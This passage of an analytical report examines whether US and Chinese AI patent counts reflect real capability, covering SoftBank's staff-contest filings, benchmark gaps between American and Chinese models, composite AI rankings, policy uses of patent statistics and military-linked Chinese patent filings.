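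In September, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 scored 40 on an earlier version of the Intelligence Index, when the leaders had 53, according to results that the newsletter The Code reproduced. That put Alibaba behind Zhipu and Moonshot, which each have fewer than half as many generative AI patents.

### How SoftBank became the largest owner

SoftBank Group, the parent of the phone operator SoftBank Corp., owns the most generative AI patents, though it is not one of the ten developers. It had 2,985 generative AI patent families by the end of 2025, only seven of them published before 2024. WIPO links the total to SoftBank's move into AI, which includes data centres and a large investment in OpenAI, but SoftBank's own statements suggest a more specific cause, a series of contests for its staff.

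In *CEO Message*, a letter to investors, SoftBank's chairman, Masayoshi Son (2023), wrote that for the first contest the group asked its employees in May and June 2023 for ideas on using generative AI and received about 52,000 in ten days. He did not mention patents.

At a SoftBank Corp. shareholders' meeting a year later, its president, Junichi Miyakawa, said that six contests, each with a first prize of 10 million yen, had drawn more than 160,000 entries (transcript, *第38回定時株主総会*, 2024). The company had already applied for more than 10,000 patents. Son said at the same meeting that these applications came from the contest ideas, and compared them with the about 6,000 that Toyota files in a year.

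The publication dates fit this account. Sonoda & Kobayashi's *IP News Bulletin for Japan and China August 2026* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, counts 252 published SoftBank applications in 2023 and 10,600 in 2025. Applications are usually published 18 months after filing, so most of those published in 2025 would have been filed between July 2023 and June 2024. That period began just after the first contest and ended around the time of the shareholders' meeting, when SoftBank reported its 10,000 filings.

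The contests therefore probably produced most of the filings. SoftBank gives one total for all six contests, so the first alone may not have produced most of them. Some of the patents could also have come from Son's own ideas. He claimed about 630 inventions in eight months and expected most of them to be "duds". Even if SoftBank had patented every one, they would make up only about a fifth of its generative AI patent families.

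About 88% of the applications published in 2025 and 2026 carry the classification code for business and administrative uses of computing, by Sonoda & Kobayashi's count. Only 15% carry the code for electronic data processing, where many machine-learning patents belong. One would expect this from a contest open to all staff, since a salesperson may know exactly where an AI assistant would save time without knowing how to train one. Son praised a young salesperson from northern Japan who had won twice in a row.

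WIPO counts far fewer generative AI families than the 10,000 applications that Son described as all relating to generative AI. Part of the difference may be because one family can include several applications, and the rest is probably due to WIPO's definition. For example, WIPO could reasonably leave out an application on a new way to schedule deliveries if it mentions a language model only in passing.

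SoftBank accounted for most of the growth in Japan's yearly total of generative AI patent families, which rose from 398 in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025. Without SoftBank, the total would have risen to about 860, an average growth rate of 47% a year instead of 210%. Japan's total would then have grown more slowly than China's instead of more than three times as fast. The world total doubled in 2025 but would have grown by about 85% without SoftBank.

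At the meeting where Son boasted of SoftBank's generative AI patent filings, probably the most in the world, Miyakawa said that Japan still had little to be proud of in generative AI compared with OpenAI's models or Google's Gemini. He was answering a shareholder's question about alliances with other Japanese companies. SoftBank was developing its own Japanese-language model, which he described as large by Japanese standards but small by global ones.

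SoftBank has since extended the method to students. Under the rules of a 2025 contest, the company takes over the right to patent every idea students submit (SoftBank, 2025). It can add examples to strengthen an application, and the student does not review the draft. If SoftBank sells or licenses the patent, the student receives a third of the profit. Entries closed in October 2025, so any resulting applications will become public in 2027 or later and could raise Japan's count again.

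### The gap between American and Chinese models

China accounted for 74.2% of AI patents and 32% of the notable models released in 2025. The United States accounted for 12.1% of the patents and 53% of the models.

Counting models has some of the same problems as counting patents. OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025 and Anthropic seven, but their best models now score almost the same. Epoch AI's list of notable models is incomplete and depends on judgement. A model also counts toward the total of every country where one of its authors works, so some models are counted more than once. Test scores avoid these problems but have others.

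Stanford HAI put the lead of the best American model over the best Chinese one at 2.7% in March 2026. In Arena's ratings for late November, the lead was 2.6%, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 1,488.

A percentage of an Arena rating means little, however. Arena uses the Elo system, which comes from chess, and only the difference between two ratings matters. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model, nothing would change in the votes, but the American lead would shrink from 2.6% to 1.6%. In a standard Elo system, a better guide is the chance that voters prefer the higher-rated model:

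chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

With a difference of 39 points in Arena rating, voters would choose the leader in about 56 of 100 direct comparisons and Kimi K3 in about 44. Many people's questions are easy enough for both models to answer well, which limits the size of the gap. Arena gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 the same rating as the company's much older Claude Opus 4.6.

The Intelligence Index uses harder tasks and shows a bigger and less stable gap. The table compares the best American model with the best Chinese open-weight model, meaning one whose developer releases the trained parameters for others to run.

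| Date in 2026 | Best American model | Best Chinese open-weight model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3 | 3 |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (53) | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 (44) | 9 |
| Late October | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (46) | 12 |

The July figure comes from an earlier update by Artificial Analysis. A Chinese company could have a stronger closed model, but it would not be much stronger, because no Chinese model scored above 50 in October. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places that month, and Google came next with 50.

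Changes to the tests explain much of the movement in the table, which seems to show China falling behind. Just before Artificial Analysis introduced the October version, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind. The new tests immediately widened the gap to 12 points, a bigger change than any in the table, although no one had released a better model.

Artificial Analysis had moved 60% of the index to tests with private questions or hidden answers. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises their models' scores without making the models more useful. 杨 also points to the greater weight on long practical tasks. If Chinese models had benefited more from public questions, the new gap is more accurate, though the old gap could also have been fair for the skills the earlier index measured.

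Moonshot did particularly well on one of the tests that Artificial Analysis dropped. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which rates the work documents that models produce, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 1,856 points and Claude Opus 5.5 has 1,866. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the two are effectively tied. One of the new tests, FrontierCode 2.0, measures whether the people who run a software project would accept a model's changes. DeepSeek's model scored 28% on it, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7%.

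The lead has probably grown since October. In November, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65, which is 19 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chinese companies have released newer models, such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, so the current gap may be smaller.

By late 2026, the American lead in model performance ranged from almost nothing on office documents to well over ten points on the harder mix of tasks. China is far ahead in patent counts.

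### What model rankings leave out

A defender of patent counts could reply that a ranking of the best models is too narrow a test. Most companies that use AI will never train a leading model. A power company that learns to predict which of its transformers will fail has a valuable skill, and patents may be one of the few public signs of it.

WIPO's list of the largest owners partly supports this argument. State Grid, China's main electricity company, has 1,144 generative AI patent families, three-quarters of them from 2024 and 2025. WIPO links them to managing the grid, predicting repairs and planning new infrastructure. Fifteen of the 25 largest owners are Chinese, including an insurer, a second power company and a mobile phone operator. The five American owners are all technology companies: Alphabet, Microsoft, IBM, Adobe and Nvidia.

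The fifteen largest owners have about 15,500 patent families in total, while inventors in China published more than 43,000 in 2024 and 2025 alone, so at least 60% of China's generative AI patents belong to smaller owners. This could mean that knowledge of AI has spread widely through the economy, but tax rules that reward a company for having a patent or two would produce the same pattern.

Rankings also emphasize first place. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), published in Fortune, argues that the United States has three leading developers while China has dozens of strong ones that take turns in the lead. Test results partly support this. In June 2026, the four highest-scoring open-weight models came from four Chinese companies: Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot (Artificial Analysis, *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model*, 2026). By July,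 Moonshot had overtaken Zhipu.

Notable models are also a little less concentrated among a few developers in China than in the United States. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released 38 of the 50 American models in 2025, or 76%. The three most productive Chinese developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tsinghua University) account for at most 19 of China's 30, or 63%.

Gul also stresses cost, which a ranking by score does not include. In July, Kimi K3 came within three points of Claude Fable 5 at about a third of the cost per task. That advantage was not unique to China, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came within one point of Claude Fable 5 and cost only slightly more per task than Kimi K3.

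But patent counts are a poor measure of this kind of breadth. None of the four companies that led the open-weight ranking in June is among WIPO's 25 largest patent owners. Patent counts give a lot of weight to companies that apply AI, such as State Grid and Ping An, and very little to the young laboratories that make Chinese AI competitive.

Patent counts are also weaker evidence of applied skill than they appear, because a company can file an application before it has built anything. SoftBank turned roughly one contest entry in 16 into a patent application. Miyakawa showed shareholders a planned AI assistant for teachers and other workers and said that the company funds the best ideas, but it probably has no product for most of its 10,000 applications. State Grid may be different, since it has a network where it can use its inventions, but its patents count the same as SoftBank's.

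Patents remain a reasonable place to start looking for applied AI. An analyst could read a random sample of State Grid's 853 recent patent families and ask the company which of the inventions are in use on its network. The analyst would learn more about Chinese engineering this way than from the total.

### Why two rising trends do not prove a link

Chinese generative AI patents have multiplied since 2023, and Chinese models have also improved quickly. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, for example, scored 11 points higher on the Intelligence Index than the previous version, with the same number of parameters. These two trends alone do not show that the patents cover the advances that improved the models.

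The trouble is that any two things that grow over the same period will appear to be related. The numbers below are invented.

| Year | Patents | Model score | Increase in patents | Increase in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | – | – |
| 2 | 150 | 32 | 50 | 12 |
| 3 | 230 | 38 | 80 | 6 |
| 4 | 340 | 52 | 110 | 14 |
| 5 | 500 | 58 | 160 | 6 |

The correlation between patent counts and AI model scores is 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. But the correlation between their yearly increases is −0.38, so scores did not tend to rise faster in years when patent counts did. Sales of electric cars also rose and could have correlated with the scores just as strongly.

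In China, more engineers, more computing power and more investment after ChatGPT's release could easily have led to both better models and more patent applications. In that case, patent counts would give some information about progress, but an analyst could get it more directly by counting the engineers and measuring the computing power.

American data also show that patent counts and model performance can move in opposite directions. By IFI CLAIMS's count, US grants of AI patents were about 7% lower in 2025 than in 2023, though American models improved greatly in that time. WIPO's count of American generative AI patent families rose by 92% a year over the same period. Whether patents appear to follow progress therefore depends on which count is used.

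Comparing many companies would be a better test than comparing two countries. A researcher could estimate an equation such as

score = company effect + year effect + β × log(1 + patents filed the year before) + γ × log(computing power) + error

The company effect accounts for lasting differences between companies, such as OpenAI's preference for secrecy. Patent counts and model performance can look related because both rise over time, so the year effect removes the progress that all developers share. The coefficient β shows whether companies that increased their patenting more than usual went on to improve their models more than usual. If β were close to zero, patent counts would add nothing to what the other figures show.

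The data for this test are not yet good enough. The researcher would have to run every model on the same tests, because a change like the one in October 2026 could obscure the effect of patents. Some of the largest developers no longer disclose how they train their models, so outsiders have to estimate the computing power. Because of the publication delay, a patent application on a method behind Kimi K3.1 Pro might appear only after the model was obsolete. The study would also need to include many lesser-known companies, because ten developers over three or four years would be too small a sample.

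Even a clearly positive β could come from something the equation leaves out, such as the number of researchers a company hired. The withdrawal of Chinese patent subsidies could help address this problem if cities ended their payments at different times. If companies in the cities that stopped first filed far fewer AI patents than similar companies elsewhere, but their models and products improved just as fast, then the missing patents would have been a poor indicator of capability.

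To test the claim about applied skill, researchers would have to replace model scores with practical results, such as the share of equipment failures that power companies predict in time or the share of faulty parts that reach factories' customers. If companies with more AI patents improved faster on these measures than similar companies with fewer, patent counts would be useful evidence of a kind of progress that model rankings cannot measure.

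## How the two governments use AI patents

Patent counts are weak evidence of how good a country's AI is, but people in both countries use them to argue about policy. Chinese officials cite China's lead as a sign that its innovation policy works, while American advocates of patent reform cite it as a warning that US law makes AI inventions too hard to protect.

### How Chinese officials and state media present the lead

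In April 2026 the state newspaper China Daily reported Stanford HAI's figure of 74.2%. Cheng (2026), in *Report affirms China's AI rise*, wrote that the findings show America's supposed lead in AI coming to an end. The article also reports the American lead in notable models and private investment. But it is selective about citations, giving the two countries' shares for research papers, where China leads by 20.6% to 12.6%, and omitting those for AI patents, where Stanford HAI puts the United States ahead by 51.9% to 29.8%.

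The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported in the same month that China holds about 61% of the world's AI patents. It gave no year or definition, so the figure could be China's share of all patents in force or its share for one year, taken from an older report.

In July, Yang Fan, a spokesperson for China's official trade promotion council, cited WIPO's data on generative AI and called China's lead "absolute". According to Guangming Daily (2026), Yang added that Chinese institutions are four of the top five patent owners. The newspaper's account does not mention that SoftBank ranks first or that only about 9% of the newest patent families are international. The council also has a business interest in patenting, since one of its agencies filed 142 AI applications for Chinese clients in the first half of 2026.

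CNIPA officials put more emphasis on quality. In CNIPA's *From Volume to Value*, deputy head Rui Wenbiao calls patent quality "a crucial indicator of innovation capability" and lists the end of cash subsidies among the agency's reforms. Cui Lingling, who runs Baidu's patent department, went further in China Daily (2026), calling high-value patents a crucial indicator for assessing AI technology. Baidu's own record fits this claim poorly, because the company has 1,902 generative AI patent families but released only one notable model in 2025.

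### Patent goals in Chinese plans

The Chinese government has included a patent target in four consecutive five-year plans, starting with the 2011 to 2015 plan, according to 姜 (2026), *国家知识产权局：我国高价值发明专利达236万件，战略性新兴产业占比超七成*. The latest target is more than 22 high-value invention patents per 10,000 people by 2030. Liang Xinxin, CNIPA's planning director, said the target helps steer resources towards priority fields. Liang also expects strategic emerging industries, which include AI, to supply a growing share of high-value patents.

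The target requires China to speed up a little. The number of high-value patents rose by about 70,000 in the first half of 2026, from 2.29 million to 2.36 million. China needs about 730,000 more by the end of 2030, or about 81,000 every half-year.

CNIPA also helps AI companies obtain patents. It has published guidance on AI patent applications, added a chapter on AI and big data to its examination guidelines, and set up 83 protection centres that cover all the strategic emerging industries, Xinhua reports. Officials also want to help write international rules on AI and intellectual property, according to the National Law Review.

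The government therefore sets a goal for the number of patents, helps applicants reach it, and cites the result as evidence of innovation. At the July 2026 briefing on the new plan, Liang described patents as an important indicator of a country's level of innovation. The government's efforts to raise the number of patents make them a less reliable indicator.

Official statistics can also make AI's share of patents look larger than it is. Xinhua reports that "new-generation information technology" accounts for 16.5% of China's valid invention patents, but that category includes the internet, cloud computing and big data as well as AI.

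### Chinese volumes in the American case for reform

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise on AI and defence. The patent chapter of its final report, *Intellectual Property* (2021), warns that the United States could lose its lead in intellectual property while China uses patents as a tool of national strategy. Annual applications for invention patents in China grew from 241,000 in 2009 to 1.4 million in 2019, while US applications grew from 456,000 to 621,000. The chapter puts China's 2019 total at about three times the US total, but these figures give a ratio of 2.3.

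The commission's case, which does not depend on the quality of the Chinese patents, starts with American courts. They have made it hard to predict whether an AI invention qualifies for a patent, and one of the commission's examples is a 2017 ruling against a patent on predictive analytics software. The USPTO can issue more generous guidance, but the Federal Circuit has held that the court need not follow it, so an inventor can satisfy an examiner and still lose in court. Companies that expect to lose keep their methods secret instead. Other engineers then cannot learn from those methods, and investors have less reason to fund a small company that a larger one could copy.

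Chinese filings can also block US patents. An invention can be patented in the US only if nobody has already published it anywhere in the world. Every published Chinese application counts as earlier work, or "prior art", even if CNIPA later rejects it. If a Chinese university publishes a trivial-looking application on a way to compress neural networks, an American company that later invents the same method cannot patent it. USPTO examiners also have to search a growing number of Chinese-language documents.

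NSCAI also worries about technical standards, such as those for 5G phones. A company that owns a patent essential to a standard can charge everyone who uses the standard. By February 2020, Huawei and ZTE had declared 5,708 patents essential to 5G, compared with 2,163 for Qualcomm and Intel. NSCAI argues that Chinese companies declare too many patents essential, but American companies may still have to pay royalties or go to court to find out which ones are.

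Others have since made similar arguments. In *Protecting Intellectual Property for National Security*, Gupta, former USPTO director Andrei Iancu and colleagues (2025) call for the government to make patents part of its economic and national security strategy and to reduce legal uncertainty. In May 2025 Cohen (2025), a specialist in Chinese patent law, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that China had overtaken the United States as the world's most active intellectual property system, and recommended stronger and more stable incentives in the United States. That year Senators Thom Tillis and Chris Coons reintroduced the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, which would replace the courts' exceptions with a statutory list of exclusions. In March 2026 Fortune (2026) published a former Trump administration official's argument that AI leadership depends on predictable patents as well as on computing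 power, talent and capital. By then the USPTO had made its examiners more receptive to AI inventions through the *Desjardins* decision, but only Congress or the Supreme Court can change the rules that bind the Federal Circuit.

The argument about secrecy and investment is plausible, but it doesn't depend on how many patents China files. China's high filing counts make the problem sound more urgent, but they don't show that broader patent eligibility would solve it.

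Broader eligibility would not change the effect of prior art, for example. Eligibility depends on whether an invention is the kind of thing that can be patented, and novelty is a separate test. The American company with the compression method would still fail the novelty test. Broader eligibility would also help foreign companies such as Samsung and Tencent, as well as IBM, obtain US patents. Foreign owners received more than half of US patents in 2024.

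Investment figures also count against the strongest version of the warning. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) reports that private investors put $67.2 billion into AI in the United States in 2023, compared with $7.8 billion in China. Cheng reports that the American figure had reached $285.9 billion by 2025. Uncertainty over patents has not kept investors out of AI as a whole. It could still hurt small companies that apply existing models to a particular industry, because these companies are easy to copy and the courts have been hardest on their patents.

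NSCAI itself gives reasons to doubt that more patents mean more innovation. It lists China's subsidies, rewards and local quotas, and it acknowledges concerns about quality. It also wants the US government to counter the "narrative" that China's filings show it is winning. One of its endnotes quotes a warning from the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, that judges who rely on simple patent counts could overcompensate the owners of less valuable technology.

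If Congress broadened patent eligibility, the number of American AI patents would probably rise even if engineers invented nothing new, because companies could patent things they now keep secret or publish. A better test of the reform than the patent count would be whether small AI companies then raised more money, or disclosed more of their methods, than similar companies that the change did not affect.

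### How much patents count in national rankings

Patent counts also reach policymakers through rankings that combine many measures into one score. The Global AI Vibrancy Tool, from the same Stanford institute as the AI Index, is one of the best documented. Its 2024 edition compares 36 countries on 42 indicators, which it groups into eight "pillars" such as research, the economy and infrastructure. The tool first converts each indicator to a scale from 0 to 100:

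indicator score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

It then takes a weighted average of the indicators in each pillar, and a weighted average of the pillars. Four senior members of the AI Index team each proposed weights from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median. AI patents have a weight of 8 out of a total of 70 in the research pillar, and the research pillar has 10 out of a total of 35. The share of patents in the whole index is therefore

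(8/70) × (10/35) = 3.3%

Notable models have a slightly higher weight, at 9 instead of 8.

In the 2023 ranking, the United States scored 70.06 and China 40.17, although China granted nearly three times as many AI patents. On the patent indicator, China scored the full 100 and the United States roughly 35. Readers can use these scores to estimate how the overall scores would change if patents had a different weight and the weights of all the other indicators were adjusted in proportion.

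| Weight of patents | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.2 | 38.2 |
| 3.3% (actual) | 70.1 | 40.2 |
| 10% | 67.6 | 44.3 |
| 20% | 64.0 | 50.5 |
| 34% | 58.9 | 59.2 |
| 50% | 53.1 | 69.1 |

China would take first place only if patents made up about a third of the index, ten times their actual weight. Few people would defend giving one of 42 indicators that much weight in a ranking of national AI strength. Users of the tool can change the weights, but moving the patent slider from 8 to its maximum of 10 raises the share of patents to only 4.0%.

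The scale also limits the effect of a surge in patenting. If China doubled its grants, its patent score would stay at 100, because the leader cannot score more. The US patent score would fall from about 35 to about 17, which would lower the overall US score by 0.6 points.

The next edition, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), extended the data to 2024 and shortened the list of indicators. The United States scored 78.60 and China 36.95, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. The change of indicators makes the two editions hard to compare, but China's growing share of patents did not bring it closer to first place.

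A Chinese state research institute also ranks the United States ahead of China. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026) describes an index of 46 countries that the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China produced with Peking University. The United States scored 78.44 in the latest edition and China 60.49, and the United States has come first in all seven years. The gap narrowed from 22.02 points in 2023 to 17.95 in 2025.

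This index counts AI patents per person, and 刘 lists this measure among the indicators on which China has narrowed the gap by more than 10 points. The index has 41 detailed indicators, so if they all had the same weight, a 10-point gain on one would raise the total by only about a quarter of a point.

### What military-linked filings reveal

An individual patent application can show what an institution is working on and sometimes which equipment it uses, while a national patent count provides almost no information about weapons. In 2025 Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records to find out how China's armed forces were using AI (report carried in the Taipei Times, 2025).

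Beihang University, known for military aviation research, applied for a patent on using DeepSeek's model to improve the decisions of drone swarms. The swarms would target "low, slow, small" threats, a military term for drones and light aircraft. Reuters found about two dozen tenders and patents that describe using AI to help drones recognise and track targets or fly in formation with little human control.

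Some applicants also name the chips they used. The Rocket Force University of Engineering, part of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), applied in June 2025 for a patent on detecting targets in remote-sensing images. The university said it had trained the model on Nvidia's A100 chips, which the US government barred from export to China in September 2022. Reuters found 35 applications from the previous two years that mention the A100, filed by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and the "Seven Sons", a group of universities under US sanctions that have long done defence research. The same institutions filed 15 AI applications that mention Huawei's competing Ascend chips.

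Applicants do not have to name their hardware, so these numbers do not show that the institutions use Nvidia's chips more than Huawei's. Reuters also could not tell whether the A100s had arrived before the ban. Nvidia replied that small quantities of old, second-hand chips do not enable anything new. But unlike the total count of 183,302 AI patents, the filings are useful evidence that military-linked researchers had access to restricted chips.

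Reuters could see only part of the recent work because patent applications usually stay confidential for 18 months. The June 2025 application would normally have stayed confidential until December 2026, so CNIPA must have published it early, as Chinese applicants can request. Reuters may not have been able to see other 2025 applications that mention the A100.

Procurement records are better evidence than patent totals of what the armed forces want to buy. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that refer to DeepSeek's models and only one that refers to Alibaba's Qwen. Someone guessing the military's preference from patent totals would probably have chosen Alibaba, which has more than twice as many generative AI patent families as DeepSeek. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that defence companies have won contracts to develop AI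 tools for the PLA.

Universities are prominent in both patent and military contract records. In Fang and colleagues' ranking, five of the ten largest owners of Chinese AI patents are universities. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* finds that eleven of the fifteen organisations that won the most AI-related military contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. The Seven Sons universities were among the leading winners. But a university's defence ties do not make all its patents military. The same engineering department may work on missile guidance and crop monitoring, so an analyst has to read the patent applications to tell which are military.

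Both governments can keep patents secret when publication would threaten national security. China handles secret defence patents separately from ordinary ones, and the US government can order an applicant not to disclose an invention. The published record therefore probably leaves out some of the most sensitive work.

Published filings can also exaggerate what an army can do. Reuters could not establish whether all the products it read about had been built. A patent application does not show whether Beihang has a working drone swarm, a simulation or only a proposal. The PLA's tenders have a similar limit. In one from November 2024, the PLA asked for robot dogs that scout in groups and clear explosives, but Reuters could not find out whether anyone had supplied them.

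Civilian inventions create the opposite problem, because a search for military terms in patents would miss much of the technology that armed forces end up using. The imaginary Beijing firm's method for recognising speech in a noisy car would work as well in an armoured vehicle, and its patent would not need to mention the army. In a real case, military contractors adopted models that DeepSeek, a commercial laboratory, had developed.

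### Whether "race" is the right word

The word "race" is accurate for a single invention, because the first applicant normally gets the patent and an application published in either country can prevent later applicants from patenting the same invention in both.

Much of the patenting behind each country's national total has little to do with the other country. A small company in Hebei that wants a patent for its tax status is trying to score 70 points in a Chinese government assessment, and the number of patents obtained in the United States does not matter to it. The Chinese government's target for high-value patents is also set per 10,000 Chinese people, so China can reach it whether American patenting rises or falls.

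WIPO's data support the same conclusion. IPWatchdog's *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling* says the small share of international patent families suggests that most owners are protecting inventions in their home markets.

The United States and China have been much more evenly matched in filings that reach beyond the home market, which come closer to direct competition. NSCAI reports that Chinese applicants filed 58,990 applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty in 2019 and American applicants filed 57,840. The treaty lets an applicant start seeking protection in many countries with a single filing. China led by 2%, although its domestic patent office received 2.3 times as many applications as the American one that year. These figures cover all technologies, so they do not show which country leads in AI, but the treaty figures cover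 applicants who were at least considering the same markets.
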